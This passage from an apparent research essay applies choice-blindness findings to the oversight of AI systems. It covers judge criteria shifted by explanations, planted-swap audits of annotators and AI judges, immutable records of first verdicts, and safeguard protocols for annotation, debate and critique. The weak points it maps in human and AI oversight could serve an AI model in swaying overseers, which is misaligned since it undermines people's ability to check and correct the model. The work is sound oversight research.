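A judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a discriminability of about 1.68 and a criterion of 0. If explanations lower the criterion to −0.5 without changing discriminability, the judge will accept about 91% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones. If the judge recorded a verdict on each answer before seeing the explanation, the developer could at least identify which acceptances depend on the explanation and check those by hand.

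The conflict is hardest to avoid when the same overseer gives the first verdict and decides whether the AI has refuted it. The overseer could instead record what she found and how confident she is, while the AI judges the item separately. Where they disagree, a third judge could read the evidence from both without knowing who reached which verdict. This adds one verdict for each disagreement. No published trial appears to have compared this arrangement with the two simpler orders.

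### Recalling a choice before seeing it again

Overseers might catch more errors in the record if they first recalled their choice in detail. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 30 students, planning three swaps for each. In one swap, the card lay face down while an interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next and what came just before the decision, but never why they had chosen that face. The student then turned the card over and saw the face they had not chosen. In the other two swaps, the student saw the card immediately and explained the choice.

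| Outcome | After guided recall (25 swaps) | Without it (48 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed at once | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Clearly identified later, around the time of the reveal | 9 (36%) | 4 (8%) |
| Identified later with less certainty | 3 (12%) | 7 (15%) |
| Missed | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |

Students detected 80% of swaps after the interview and 33% without it. The paper gives slightly different totals in places, but the gap is too large for this to matter. However, students in the interview condition objected immediately to only 32% of swaps, and an annotation platform would usually have to rely on immediate objections.

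Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes with expert help, but their result is better evidence that people can remember the face they chose. A student who has spent half an hour describing a woman's eyes and smile will probably notice a different woman, even if those features didn't influence the choice. The interviewer also knew which cards the experimenters had swapped, and no group had an equally long conversation about something else.

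The interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes. At that length, interviews about 20 comparisons would take between six and 15 hours. A quicker version would have the annotator write one sentence about the answer she chose before the platform displays it again. She would have to use her memory before the display could influence it, but nobody seems to have tested whether one sentence is enough.

### Planted swaps as an audit

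Developers can use the choice blindness experiment to measure how well overseers check their records. The platform saves each annotator's original choices, later shows her a selection of them with a few swapped, and gives her a button to reject any that are wrong. Rejecting an unswapped choice counts as a false alarm. Taya and colleagues found no false alarms in the written explanations in their face experiment.

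The audit doesn't have to involve deception. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, describes an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces and could press a button to say that they had preferred the other one. People who didn't know that some of their choices would be swapped missed 58% of the swaps. Those who were told to look for swaps missed 24%. A warning therefore makes people much better at noticing swaps, but a developer who wants to know how annotators normally behave needs swaps they don't expect.

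Developers can learn little about an individual annotator from a few swaps. An annotator who catches 42% of swaps, the rate for unwarned people in Vogel's experiment, has about an 11% chance (0.58⁴) of missing all four in a set. At detection rates as low as Wu's, most annotators would miss all four. Missing a swap also does not mean the original choice was careless. Developers should therefore use the audit to compare page designs across many annotators, not to dismiss people who miss a few swaps.

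When someone doesn't report a swap, it is also hard to tell whether they noticed it, because some participants in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* detected swaps without reporting them. Asking for a confidence rating might reveal some of these cases, since voters in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* were less confident about swapped answers.

Audits can also cause harm. In Vogel's experiment, people who missed a swap became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, even if they had expected swaps. Developers should keep swapped items out of training data, tell annotators about the swaps afterwards, and never plant them in a live conversation, where the wrong reply would influence the rest of the conversation.

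In the equivalent test for an AI judge, the developer tells the judge which option it chose earlier, falsely in some trials and correctly in others, as Wu did. The developer should run the test with and without the judge's first explanation in the context window. Passing the test shows only that the judge can check a record.

### A record that nobody can overwrite

The simplest safeguard is for the platform to store the overseer's first choice permanently and add any revision as a new entry, so that the record does not depend on anyone's memory. If a faulty page later presents the wrong answer as her choice and she confirms it, the original label is still stored.

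Each entry should contain the full text of both the chosen and the rejected answer, because the label "A" alone becomes misleading if a program later changes their order. It should also include the time and any advice or criticism the overseer had seen. Text takes up negligible storage space.

The original record is also needed to tell which reports of errors are right. Suppose the page shows the wrong choice once in 1,000 displays, and annotators catch 76% of these errors but also object to 2.4% of correct displays, as some participants did in the online experiment by Marchant and colleagues. In 100,000 displays, annotators would report 76 real errors and about 2,400 false ones, so only 3% of reports would be right.

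A permanent record cannot correct a bad first verdict or a misclick. It might make the overseer more committed to her first verdict if she sees it whenever she judges again, so the developer should hide the record from her until someone needs to check it.

### A protocol for each setting

The table combines these safeguards with some that act after the first verdict. "Tested here" means researchers have compared overseers with and without the element in that setting, though the results may be mixed. "Tested elsewhere" refers to tests on other tasks, such as hiring, clinical imaging or judging faces. Nobody appears to have tested any of the three protocols as a whole.

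| Setting | Element | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn annotation | Fix the criteria before seeing any replies | Tested elsewhere |
| Multi-turn annotation | Announce at the start that reviewers will examine the reasoning | Tested elsewhere |
| Multi-turn annotation | Record a probability for each pair | Untested |
| Multi-turn annotation | Let a program choose the replies, and judge all pairs at the end | Untested |
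| Multi-turn annotation | Have a second annotator judge a sample of pairs blind | Tested elsewhere |
| Multi-turn annotation | Plant swaps in a separate audit | Tested elsewhere |
| Multi-turn annotation | Keep a permanent record of each first choice | Untested |
| Debate | Hear arguments for both answers before the final verdict | Tested here |
| Debate | State no verdict until the debate ends | Untested |
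| Debate | Ask whether the same argument would convince if it favoured the other side | Tested elsewhere |
| Debate | Announce at the start that the judge must justify the verdict | Tested elsewhere |
| Debate | Record a final probability instead of a bare choice | Untested |
| Debate | Keep a permanent record of the verdict and the transcript | Untested |
| Critique | Record findings and a probability before reading the critique | Tested elsewhere |
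| Critique | Show the AI's evidence without its conclusion | Tested here |
| Critique | For AI judges, lock quoted evidence before scoring, but allow additions | Locking tested elsewhere, additions untested |
| Critique | Send disagreements to a third judge who does not know who reached which verdict | Untested |
| Critique | Keep a permanent record of the verdicts before and after the critique | Untested |
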